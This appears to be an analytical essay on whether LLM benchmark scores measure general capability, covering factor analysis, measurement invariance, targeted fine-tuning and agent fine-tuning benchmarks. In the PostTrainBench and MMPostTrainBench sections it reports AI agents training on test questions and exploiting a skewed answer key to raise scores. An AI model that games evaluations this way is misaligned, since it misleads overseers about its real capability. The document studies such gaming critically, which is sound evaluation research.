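The number of factors depends strongly on the rule used to choose it. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* recovered eight factors from 60 models and 44 benchmarks using less strict criteria than parallel analysis. Even when parallel analysis keeps only one factor, the others can carry some information. In Zhu's data, three factors predicted a withheld benchmark of economically useful work slightly better than the average of the other scores did, explaining 81% of the variance instead of 77%. The three factors did better than the average with linear prediction methods, which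 fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

### Is the dominant factor just size?

Large models usually outscore small ones on almost every benchmark, so a dominant factor could just reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns investigated this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BBH.

An ordinary factor analysis with five factors produced one that accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. This factor correlated with the logarithm of the number of parameters ($R^2 = 0.474$), even though the analysis did not use the models' sizes.

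Kearns then made two changes to produce what the thesis calls the structured capabilities model. One was to let each capability depend on size:

$$z = w \log n + u$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, $w$ is how much each capability rises with log size, and $u$ is the part of capability that size doesn't predict. The other was to transform the scores so that a straight-line relationship with capability becomes an S-shaped one. Apart from scaling, the transformed score is

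$$x' = \log\frac{s-c}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. Raw scores flatten out near the guessing level and near 100%, and the transformation stretches them back out.

With both changes, three large factors appeared, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first loaded most heavily on simpler tasks such as counting objects and reading tables. The second covered common-sense tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size, and that the "artificial general ability" factor in a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac probably was too.

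The thesis's own comparisons don't support that conclusion very well. Transforming the scores without adding size already produced factors of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation was mostly responsible for splitting the dominant factor. Adding size improved two criteria that balance fit against complexity but slightly worsened all four measures of absolute fit. The three new factors also correlate with size, with $R^2$ values of 0.38 to 0.55.

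A factor that correlates with model size can still be a measure of capability. If larger models are more capable, any good measure of capability will correlate with size. More than half of the variation in the original dominant factor was also unrelated to size.

Kearns next tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a new task. The test withheld one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld subtask. It then measured the error in predicting the highest 20%.

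| Prediction based on | Average squared error (transformed scores) |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model predicted every subtask better than model size alone, which is good evidence that benchmark scores carry information about ability beyond the number of parameters. Its advantage over principal components, the next-best method, was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). Kearns's test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. Comparing the published errors subtask by subtask is more sensitive, but still gives a $p$ of about 0.18. About 70% of the advantage over principal components came from one subtask, Temporal Sequences.

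Kearns calls the model "purely observational" and does not claim that its capabilities cause the scores. The result is therefore compatible with several interpretations of the factors, including that some of them partly reflect test preparation.

### What targeting does to a factor estimate

To see how well a factor resists targeting, take six standardized benchmarks that each load 0.8 on a single capability. The remaining variance of each benchmark is $\psi = 1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. A common way to estimate capability, which Zhu also uses, is the regression estimate. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. With $p$ benchmarks and equal loadings, the weight is

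$$\frac{\lambda/\psi}{1 + p\lambda^2/\psi} = \frac{0.8/0.36}{1 + 6 \times 0.64/0.36} \approx 0.19$$

If a developer raises one benchmark score by one standard deviation without changing the model's capability, the capability estimate still rises by 0.19. A model with that estimate should score only 0.15 higher on each benchmark (0.8 × 0.19), so the other 0.85 of the gain is residual.

| Benchmarks raised by one unit | Rise in capability estimate | Change in residual on each targeted benchmark | Change in residual on each untargeted benchmark |
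|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | +0.85 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.57 | +0.54 | −0.46 |
| 6 | 1.14 | +0.09 | – |

Targeting a single benchmark is therefore easy to detect in the residuals, while targeting all six is almost undetectable there. A real one-unit rise in capability would raise every score by 0.8 and the estimate by 0.91, which is slightly less than one because the method allows for noise. A trick that raised all six scores by 0.8 would raise the estimate by the same amount, so no calculation on these scores could distinguish it from a real improvement.

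A factor estimate can be as easy to manipulate as an average of benchmark scores, or easier. If all the benchmarks have equal loadings, the estimate is a constant multiple of the average standardized score, so the two rank models identically. If the loadings differ, the estimate can be easier to manipulate, because a developer who knows the loadings can target the benchmark that affects it most. For example, if one benchmark loads 0.95 and five others load 0.7, a one-unit gain on the first raises the estimate by 0.65, while the same gain on any other raises it by 0.09.

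Factor analysis improves on an average by also producing residuals, which can point to suspicious scores. But residuals are weak evidence about a single model. In the example with equal loadings, the residuals on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.55 among untargeted models, so about 6% of these models would have a residual of 0.85 or more on any given benchmark by chance. A large residual can also reflect a real specialty, as when a programming company's model is unusually good at programming.

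*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates these specialties separately from general ability. It analyzes more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard using a bifactor model, which has one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark, and relates the factors to the models' size and type of training. Some models used a chat template, a standard layout for conversations that usually goes with instruction tuning. They were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, but 0.22 units lower on the general factor and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR.

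One would expect this pattern from training aimed at a particular kind of task. The IFEval gain is not necessarily inflation, because IFEval is meant to measure instruction following, which is a useful skill. But the gain is poor evidence that a model has become more capable in general, and a simple average of the six benchmarks would count it as a general improvement.

The distinction matters most at the top of the leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues found that only one of the models in the top 1% by reported score was also in the top 1% on the general factor, although about 90% of them were in the top 10%. Some of this change in ranking is probably due to noise in the estimates, since the leading models differ only slightly.

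### When several benchmarks reward the same trick

Skill at multiple choice is the clearest example of a test-taking skill that could be mistaken for capability. All the BBH tasks in Kearns's data were multiple choice, and the scoring program counted the letter the model rated most likely as its answer. A model that was better at this format would have scored higher on all 19 subtasks. The 72% factor may therefore partly reflect that skill, but the data can't show how much, because no subtask used another format.

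Researchers can look for an effect of format by comparing benchmarks that differ in format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. For the three concepts tested in more than one format (reasoning, comprehension and refusal), they examined whether sharing a concept or sharing a format better predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Format was the stronger predictor, with a regression coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for concept.

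Most of that effect came from benchmarks where another language model graded the answers. Those benchmarks formed a clear group, while multiple-choice tests and free-response tests with exact answers were harder to separate. The study is therefore good evidence that the method of testing creates shared variation, but weaker evidence that multiple choice in particular does. However, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked them more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers, which fits the multiple-choice explanation.

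Desai and colleagues also found that scores on capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as scores on those with the same label, so tests of "knowledge" and "reasoning" were hard to tell apart. One general ability could drive scores on both, or both could reward the same test-taking habits. Factor analysis alone can't distinguish these explanations.

A trick that affects only some benchmarks is easier to detect, because those benchmarks correlate more with one another than the general factor predicts. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a one-factor model fitted the older version of Hugging Face's leaderboard poorly, and that allowing extra correlations between particular benchmarks improved the fit. Such correlations may come from a shared format, shared training data or a shared narrower ability.

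### Measurement invariance

Comparing models by a factor estimate assumes measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition, from the statistician William Meredith:

$$F(x \mid z, g) = F(x \mid z)$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of scores and $g$ is the group a model belongs to, such as models from one developer. The equation means that models with the same capability $z$ have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

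For a single benchmark, one can write the factor equation with an intercept $\alpha$, the score expected from a model with a capability of zero:

$$x = \alpha + \lambda z + e$$

Metric invariance requires the loading $\lambda$ to be the same in every group, and strong invariance also requires the same intercept $\alpha$. Training that targets a benchmark raises $\alpha$ for the models that receive it. If the training helps weak models more than strong ones, as practice with an unfamiliar format often does, it also lowers $\lambda$. Leaderboard comparisons need strong invariance because, with equal loadings alone, one group could still score higher than another at every level of capability.

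Sühr and colleagues argue that we can't assume this condition holds when developers have fine-tuned their models on different data. They point out that MMLU has 1,763 law questions but only 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law could therefore raise its average considerably, but few people would say it had become more generally intelligent. They accept that the ranking can still be useful for competition, and object only to treating it as a measurement.

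### Testing a group of suspected models

An evaluator who suspects that a group of models has targeted a benchmark can first estimate every model's capability from the other benchmarks. The next step is to fit this regression to the scores on the suspected benchmark:

$$x = \alpha + \lambda \hat z + \beta g + \gamma g \hat z + e$$

$\hat z$ is the capability estimate, and $g$ is 1 for suspected models and 0 for the rest. If $\gamma$ is zero, $\beta$ is how many more points suspected models score than other models of equal capability. If $\gamma$ isn't zero, the loading differs between the groups, so the advantage depends on capability.

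When such a difference appears on an individual question, psychologists call it differential item functioning. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes the usual check, which uses logistic regression to predict whether each answer is right from ability and group, and applies it to students. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison between AI models. It matches them on ability, then compares 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, and 48 closed models with 33 mostly open-weight ones.

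A question's difficulty can change substantially for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure, such as the language it is written in. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with their translations. On average, 48% of the questions in MGSM, a multilingual set of math word problems, differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions after allowing for ability. Across MGSM and a multilingual MMLU, the average shift was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

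The regression can detect much smaller shifts in a group of models than in a single model. In the six-benchmark example, models with the same estimate from five benchmarks still differ on the sixth, with a standard deviation of about 0.65. With 50 suspected models and 50 others, the standard error of $\beta$ is about 0.13, so the evaluator could detect a shift of roughly 0.26 standard deviations. With only one suspected model, the shift would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations.

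Even a clear shift doesn't prove inflation. The suspected models may have learned a narrower skill that the benchmark tests and the others don't.

### Why the test fails when every benchmark was targeted

The test compares a group's lead on one benchmark with its lead on the rest, so it assumes that scores on the rest are not inflated. Suppose that suspected models are no more capable than others, but their scores are inflated by 0.8 on each of the six benchmarks. Models with one more unit of capability and no inflation would produce the same scores. The suspected models' estimated capability will therefore be too high, their lead will be the same on every benchmark, and the test will not detect the inflation.

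Targeting five of the six can be even more misleading. These two explanations predict the same scores:

| | Targeting | Real capability |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected models' lead in capability | 0 | 1 |
| Extra points on Benchmarks 1 to 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Extra points on Benchmark 6 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Observed lead on Benchmarks 1 to 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Observed lead on Benchmark 6 | 0 | 0 |

Benchmark 6 is the only one that measures the suspected models correctly, but an evaluator who assumes that most benchmarks are sound will choose the second explanation and conclude that Benchmark 6 is unfair to them. Adding more models wouldn't help, because the two explanations would still fit equally well.

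The evaluator can resolve this only with outside knowledge that at least one benchmark is untargeted. Psychologists call a test item an anchor if they trust it to work equally well for both groups. If Benchmark 6 is the anchor, the groups have equal capability and the 0.8 gap on the other five is the effect of targeting. With equal loadings, this is the same calculation as estimating inflation from new questions, with the anchor as the new test. For groups of 50 models, the standard error is about 0.17 with one anchor and 0.14 with three.

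Benchmarks released after the models' training ended and benchmarks with private tasks are good candidates for an anchor. The trick under investigation must also not raise scores on the anchor. For example, to detect skill at multiple choice, the anchor must use a different format, such as written answers, and the suspected models must not have had extra practice with that format either.

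## Using fine-tuning as an experiment on capability factors

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model knows which benchmark the training data targeted, so the other benchmarks can serve as anchors. People who study models that others have trained usually have to guess which benchmark was targeted. Public leaderboards hold results for thousands of fine-tuned models, but an experiment that compares these models can mix up the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the base model.

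### Why the base model matters

Suppose variants of base model P solve 40% of the problems on a mathematics test and variants of base model Q solve 20%, whether or not they are instruction-tuned. Developers prefer P for chatbots, so they have instruction-tuned 80 of its 100 variants but only 20 of Q's 100. The instruction-tuned models then average 36% and the others 24%. Someone who ignored the base models would conclude that instruction tuning adds 12 points, although it makes no difference among variants of the same base model.

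Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this mistake in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a study of over 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They identified each variant's base model from its name, architecture and number of parameters, then ran a separate principal component analysis on the variants of each of the eight most common base models. In five groups, scores varied together in nearly the same way. The variants of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B followed different patterns, so a single analysis of the whole leaderboard mixes groups whose scores vary in different ways.

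The difference affects predictions too. Jin and colleagues hid half of the scores on three of the six benchmarks for variants of Qwen2.5-14B, then estimated the missing scores twice, once using all 4,576 models on the leaderboard and once using only the 332 variants. They repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the three benchmarks. The smaller dataset gave a lower average error in 19 of them, and in 16 the error fell by more than a quarter.

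After adjusting for the base model's pretraining compute, Jin and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning raises IFEval scores by 13.9 points and MATH scores by 3.7, and lowers MMLU-Pro scores by 4.4. They warn that even with this adjustment, the estimates are causal effects only if developers apply the same mix of fine-tuning to every base model. The estimates are biased if, for example, developers choose Qwen more often for mathematics because it responds well to mathematical fine-tuning.

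### Hierarchical Component Analysis

Jin and colleagues base their method on two hypotheses. The first is that a few capabilities determine benchmark scores in the same way for every base model, which is a form of measurement invariance. The second is that, among the variants of one base model, the capabilities form a hierarchy in which improving one can improve those below it, but not those above. With three capabilities, the hypotheses are

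$$x = Gz$$

$$z_1 = \epsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = w_{12} z_1 + \epsilon_2, \qquad z_3 = w_{13} z_1 + w_{23} z_2 + \epsilon_3$$

As before, $x$ is a model's list of scores and $z$ its capabilities. $G$ is the table of loadings. The weights $w$ can differ between base models. Each source $\epsilon$ is an independent influence, such as a particular kind of training data, that acts directly on one capability.

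Hierarchical Component Analysis (HCA) infers capabilities from scores. It begins with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent combinations of scores, called sources. For each base model $k$, this step produces a matrix $M_k$ that converts scores into sources. It works only if the sources are not normally distributed. If they were, many rotations would fit equally well, as happens in ordinary factor analysis.

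If the hypotheses are right, $M_k = B_k H$, where $H$ converts scores into capabilities and is the same for all base models. $B_k$ converts capabilities into sources and has only zeros above its diagonal, because no capability depends on one below it in the hierarchy. The first row of $M_k$ must therefore point in the same direction for every base model. The second row can include a different multiple of the first row for each model, so removing the part that lies along the first row should leave a direction that all the base models share. The same applies to the third row after removing the parts that lie along the first two.

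For example, suppose there are two benchmarks and two capabilities. One base model's table has the rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and another's has (3, 0) and (−4, 2). Both first rows point along Benchmark 1. Removing the Benchmark 1 component from the second rows leaves (0, 1) and (0, 2), which both point along Benchmark 2. The data therefore fit a hierarchy in which the first capability affects the second, with a weight of 1 in the first base model and 2 in the second. The reverse order doesn't fit, because (−1, 1) and (−4, 2) point in different directions. HCA uses this asymmetry to infer which capability affects the other.

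Independent component analysis does not determine the order of the sources, so HCA tries every order. Three sources have six possible orders, so four base models have 1,296 combinations of orders. HCA keeps the combination whose implied sources are closest to independent, using a score that would be zero for a perfect fit.

### The three factors

Of the five base models with similar patterns, Jin and colleagues kept Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, and dropped Qwen2-7B because the hierarchy fitted better without it. For the four they kept, the departure from independence was at most 0.04, which is a close fit, but the researchers chose them partly because they fit.

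The first factor draws mostly on BBH and MMLU-Pro, and Jin and colleagues interpret it as general reasoning. The second, which they call instruction following, combines IFEval (weight 0.93) and the hardest problems in MATH (weight 0.77). The third, advanced mathematics, is almost identical to the MATH score, with a weight of 1.00 on MATH and at most 0.04 on any other benchmark. In the fitted hierarchy, general reasoning affects instruction following, which affects mathematics.

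The factors' names are partly a matter of choice, because even with unlimited data, HCA can determine each factor only up to a mixture with the factors above it. Jin and colleagues picked the mixture that best matched a single benchmark, so the close matches are partly by design. A factor that consists only of MATH also can't separate mathematical ability from familiarity with that benchmark, so anything that raises the MATH score, including a leak of its questions, would count as a gain in advanced mathematics.

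Even among variants of the same base model, the hierarchy could have other explanations. Developers who invest heavily in instruction data may also add mathematics data. IFEval and MATH scores would then rise together even if neither skill affected the other, which would violate the assumption that the sources are independent. Deliberately changing one factor would test the hierarchy more directly.

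### Training on instructions, testing on mathematics

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's prompts, using GPT-4 to write the answers because the benchmark has no reference answers. A web summary of the same title (2025) reports roughly 500 examples, and each model went through them three times. The table shows IFEval scores before and after fine-tuning in percent, and changes on the other four benchmarks in points.

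| Base model | IFEval | MATH (hardest level) | BBH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 → 50 | 23 → 28 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 → 55 | 29 → 32 | +2 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 → 50 | 5 → 5 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 → 63 | 13 → 12 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The IFEval gains are hard to interpret, because training on the test's own prompts is contamination. The MATH results are more informative, since the training prompts weren't MATH problems. The two Qwen models improved by five and three points. Llama-3-8B's MATH score did not change in the paper, although the web summary lists it among the models that gained. Gemma's score fell by one point, but the hierarchy was not meant to cover Gemma.

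The Qwen models may have gained because following instructions more carefully makes a model better at mathematics, for example by helping it read the problem correctly. Alternatively, they may have already solved these problems but presented the answers in a form that the scoring program rejected. Jin and colleagues accept that answer formatting may explain part of the gain, and they note that instruction following is not the mathematical reasoning MATH is meant to measure.

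The second interpretation seems more likely, because five hundred general instructions contain little mathematics to learn from. Models write out their answers on only two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, IFEval and MATH. The leaderboard scores the other four by comparing the probabilities of fixed options, so better formatting can't help much there. Scores on those four barely rose for the Qwen models, and some fell.

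Formatting could also explain why Llama didn't gain. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by about a fifth. If better formatting had raised every model's score by the same proportion, Llama would have risen only from 5 to 6, a difference that rounding and chance could hide. Gemma would have risen from 13 to about 16, so its result fits this explanation less well. A third possibility, specific to Qwen, is that fine-tuning made memorized problems easier to recall. Wu and colleagues found that a related Qwen model could complete more than half of MATH500 from memory.

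Regrading the answers could separate the first two explanations. If the Qwen model without fine-tuning had written the right answer somewhere in its response to the extra 5% of problems, the gain would come from formatting. Another check would be to fine-tune copies on 500 examples unrelated to following instructions. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the content of the training data mattered.

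Jin and colleagues also tried to change the first factor by fine-tuning on BBH, but even BBH scores improved only marginally. They suggest that general reasoning depends mainly on pretraining compute, which fits their finding that BBH scores rise fairly regularly with compute.

### Two more base models change the first factor

Jin and colleagues tested how stable the factors were by adding the variants of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The second and third factors stayed much the same. The first changed from general reasoning to a trade-off, with BBH and MMLU-Pro on one side and more specialized skills such as instruction following on the other.

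The change seems to come from an ambiguity in the data. For several base models, the first step of HCA finds both a source that resembles general reasoning and one that resembles the trade-off. Putting either one first gives about the same error, so a small change in the data can switch their order. The two added groups are also small, with 65 and 94 models, while each of the original four has more than 150. Jin and colleagues say it is hard to argue that one version makes more sense than the other.

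A second check excluded variants that scored lower on average than their base model. The overall pattern held, but the departure from independence rose from 0.04 to 0.13, and BBH and MMLU-Pro scores varied much less. Some of the apparent differences in general reasoning were therefore damage from bad fine-tuning.

These results make the first factor a poor measure of inflation. If a developer's training raised IFEval and lowered BBH, the change would count as a loss of general reasoning in one version of the analysis and as movement along a trade-off in the other. The link from instruction following to mathematics is more stable, since it appears with both four and six base models. But it may not reflect mathematical ability, because a shared need for well-formatted answers would also produce a link in both analyses.

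### Gains and losses on untargeted benchmarks

Training a model for one benchmark can harm its performance on other tasks. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (Zhou et al., 2023) showed that small models trained on leaked benchmark data could outscore much larger ones on those benchmarks while getting worse at other tasks. Later studies have found both gains and losses on other tasks, depending on how closely those tasks resemble the target benchmark.

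*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports experiments that selected pretraining documents to match one benchmark at a time. For each of the ten benchmarks, training on the matching dataset gave the best score or tied for best. Targeting ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also improved scores on ARC-Challenge and MMLU. Targeting Winogrande helped with another language test, LAMBADA, but lowered scores on MMLU and other knowledge tests.

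Narrow targeting can also lower the average. Without targeting, models in the same study averaged 56.0 on the ten benchmarks. Selecting documents that resembled code from GitHub lowered this to 52.3, while selecting documents to match a varied set of other benchmarks raised it to 60.9.

Results for agents are mixed. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) describes a model that Mercor trained on practice tasks for its own benchmark of professional work. The model rose from 17th to 4th on that benchmark's leaderboard and improved on all three other benchmarks tested, including by 5.7 points on APEX. This is evidence of real improvement, but APEX comes from the same company and covers similar professions. Mercor also sells training data, so it has an interest in the result.

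*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* reaches a less favorable conclusion. It tests models trained on records of agents solving SWE-bench tasks, using new tasks built around Django, a framework for making websites. Rankings on the established benchmarks often did not carry over to the new tasks.

The type of training task may explain some of the disagreement. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* compares training environments for agents and finds that performance in unfamiliar domains correlates strongly with how much information the agent has to process at each step and how much planning the task requires. If the type of task does matter, the same gain on a target could come with very different amounts of general improvement.

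### PostTrainBench

A thorough study of these side effects would need many base models, each fine-tuned separately for many different benchmarks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran experiments close to this, but to test whether AI agents can fine-tune models. Each agent receives a base model, one target benchmark, ten hours on a single H100 chip, and internet access. It finds or writes its own training data and submits a fine-tuned model. With four base models and seven benchmarks, each agent has 28 assignments, and the leading agents attempted each one three times.

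The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The companies' instruction-tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. In the ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reached 27.9%. Agents did better than the companies on a few narrow targets. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correct calls to software functions, one agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version.

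Much of the average gain came from learning to answer in the right format. Qwen3-1.7B initially scored 8.5% on GPQA, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring program couldn't read most of its answers. Rank and colleagues expect that teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers could raise the average to around 30%.

They also tested the base models without any training but with solved examples in the prompt.

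| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Best agent's fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| BFCL | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 |
| GPQA | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| HealthBench (easy subset) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 |
| HumanEval | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 |

Outside BFCL, ten hours of fine-tuning raised scores little more than putting a few examples in the prompt did. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts with examples also left out the chat format, but it still shows that an untrained model's score is a poor starting point for measuring a gain in capability. The newer version that *RSI-Prime* (2026) describes has only six benchmarks and leaves out BFCL. Nearly half of its weight is on AIME and GPQA, where scores have been hard to raise.

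PostTrainBench scores each fine-tuned model only on its target benchmark, so it doesn't show how training for one benchmark changes scores on the others. Anyone with the models could measure these side effects by testing each one on the other six benchmarks, which would take 168 more evaluations for each agent's set of 28 models.

The targeted gains could still be inflated. Agents can run the target's scoring script as they work, so they may select versions that scored well by chance. Some also trained on test data. An AI judge flagged Claude Opus 4.6 for contamination in 12 of 84 runs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, which are labeled "train" on Hugging Face. The same labeling problem put GPQA into Soofi S's training data.

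PostTrainBench replaces a flagged model's score with its base model's. This is a sensible penalty in a competition, but it would bias an estimate of what fine-tuning does. It would be better to analyze the flagged models separately. If they gained as much as the others on their target benchmarks but less on other benchmarks, that would be good evidence that contamination builds less general skill than other fine-tuning does.

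### Testing on benchmarks outside the target

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMPostTrainBench*, partly fill this gap for models that handle images, audio and video. They give agents the same kind of assignment on eight benchmarks but also test the submitted models on two others from different categories. They chose those two benchmarks in advance, so nobody could pick them for their flattering results.

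The agents all started from Qwen3-Omni, which is already instruction-tuned, so there was less to gain from formatting. Of the 48 average scores, one for each agent on each benchmark, 52.1% were below the starting model's. Side effects were sometimes larger than the targeted gains:

| Agent | Target | Change on target | Average change on the two other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | MMMU-Pro (images) | +1.35 | +4.08 |
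| Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash | MMMU-Pro (images) | +2.80 | −4.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | JointAVBench (audio and video) | +4.97 | −15.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OmniVideoBench (audio and video) | −7.75 | −11.68 |

The first two agents both raised the score on the same target benchmark, but one also raised scores on the remaining benchmarks while the other lowered them. The target score therefore gives little indication of whether a model's improvement extends to other benchmarks. The two columns aren't perfectly matched, because the change on the target is an average of three runs and the other figures come from one of those runs.

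The JointAVBench result is explained by the benchmark's answer key, in which 91.58% of the correct answers are D, so a model can score well without watching or listening to anything. Gemini's submitted model answered D 65.91% of the time. Liu and colleagues flagged this as exploiting a pattern in the answers, and the model's large score drops on other benchmarks confirm that it had not become more capable in general.

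### A design for splitting a gain

None of these studies combines a known target, an appropriate control group and a broad set of untargeted benchmarks. An experiment with all three could estimate how much of a gain reflects a more general capability. The design proposed below combines parts of the studies above and needs validation before anyone relies on it.

The experimenter fine-tunes several copies of one base model on data aimed at the target, and several other copies on the same amount of unrelated text with the same training settings. The experimenter then tests all the copies on the target and on untargeted benchmarks chosen in advance. Unlike train-before-test, which gives every model the targeted training to make a comparison fair, this design withholds it from some copies to measure its effect.

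The control copies are necessary because any fine-tuning can change a model. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) measures this for character traits rather than capabilities. The experimenters fine-tuned three copies of each of three models on data meant to encourage no trait in particular. In Qwen3.5-9B, this still shifted traits about half as much as training aimed at a different trait typically did. Experiments on training data can also follow *Benchmark Shadows* (2026), which keeps the model design, optimizer and training budget fixed and includes a separate run that changes only the learning-rate schedule.

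In this invented example, each score is the average of several copies:

| | Target | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y | Benchmark Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 60 | 55 | 40 |
| After control training | 52 | 59 | 55 | 41 |
| After targeted training | 64 | 62 | 57 | 42 |
| Effect of targeting | +12 | +3 | +2 | +1 |

The target rose by 14 points in total, but two of those also appeared with control data, which leaves 12. The next step is to estimate how much the underlying capability changed, using only the untargeted benchmarks. If $d_j$ is the effect on benchmark $j$ and $\lambda_j$ its loading, the least-squares estimate is

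$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j d_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The part of the target's gain that this change explains is $\lambda_T \hat\Delta$, where $\lambda_T$ is the target's loading. The rest is specific to the target:

$$s_T = d_T - \lambda_T \hat\Delta$$

When all the loadings are equal, the explained part is the average effect on the untargeted benchmarks, (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2. So 2 of the 12 points reflect capability and 10 are specific to the target. If the target's loading were 1.5 times that of the others, 3 points would reflect capability and 9 would be specific to the target.

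Three benchmarks give only a rough estimate. If X, Y and Z are a random sample of suitable benchmarks, the standard error of their average is about 0.6, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5. That interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no gain in capability, although most of the 12 points are clearly specific to the target. With twelve benchmarks that had the same average and varied as much, the interval would be about 1.4 to 2.6.

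### How the split can go wrong

The calculation assumes that targeted training affects the untargeted benchmarks only by changing the capability they share with the target. At least two other explanations would produce exactly the same effects. The figures below are in points, with averages for the untargeted benchmarks:

| Explanation | Gain in capability | Shared format, on all benchmarks | Forgetting, on untargeted benchmarks | Specific to the target |
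|---|---|---|---|---|
| The design's assumption | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Practice with a shared format | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Real gain offset by forgetting | 5 | 0 | −3 | 7 |

Fine-tuning on a benchmark's format can raise scores on other benchmarks that share it, and this can be mistaken for a gain in capability. Some of the untargeted benchmarks should therefore use a different format from the target's. It would also help to fine-tune a second control group on unrelated content in the target's format. If scores rise as much in that group as in the targeted group, the content of the targeted data contributed little.

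Forgetting causes the opposite error by hiding a real gain. For example, fine-tuning on mathematics can improve a model's reasoning while making it worse at other tasks. Mixing general data into the training of every copy reduces forgetting. Testing at several stages of training can reveal it, since scores that rise early and fall later suggest forgetting.

The loadings may be wrong too. They need to come from models outside the experiment, preferably variants of the same base model, because Jin and colleagues found that the correlations between scores differ across groups. Targeted training could also change how a benchmark relates to capability, which would break measurement invariance. Scores also flatten near the top and bottom of a scale, so a model that solves only 5% of the hardest MATH problems could improve considerably with little change in its score.

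The untargeted benchmarks must also be free of contamination. If the targeted data contains reworded questions from Benchmark X, X's three-point gain makes the estimate of the capability gain too high and the estimate of the target-specific gain too low. The experimenter chose the training data, so checking it is easier than checking a commercial model's.

Even when the split is correct, the target-specific part of a gain is not necessarily inflation. In the IFEval experiment, Qwen2.5-7B gained 17 points on IFEval and an average of 1.2 on the other five benchmarks. With equal loadings and no control group, the calculation would count 15.8 points as target-specific. Some of those points may reflect real skill at following instructions, which the other benchmarks hardly test, and others may come from memorized prompts. Testing the model on new instructions written in a different style would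 help separate the two.

The result also applies only to the base model and training data in the experiment. The same IFEval prompts added 17 points for one model and 47 for another, so experimenters would need to repeat the experiment on several base models before drawing a general conclusion. For a model already on a leaderboard, the experiment can estimate the typical effect of the developer's method only if the developer has released the base model and described the training data well enough for others to reproduce it.
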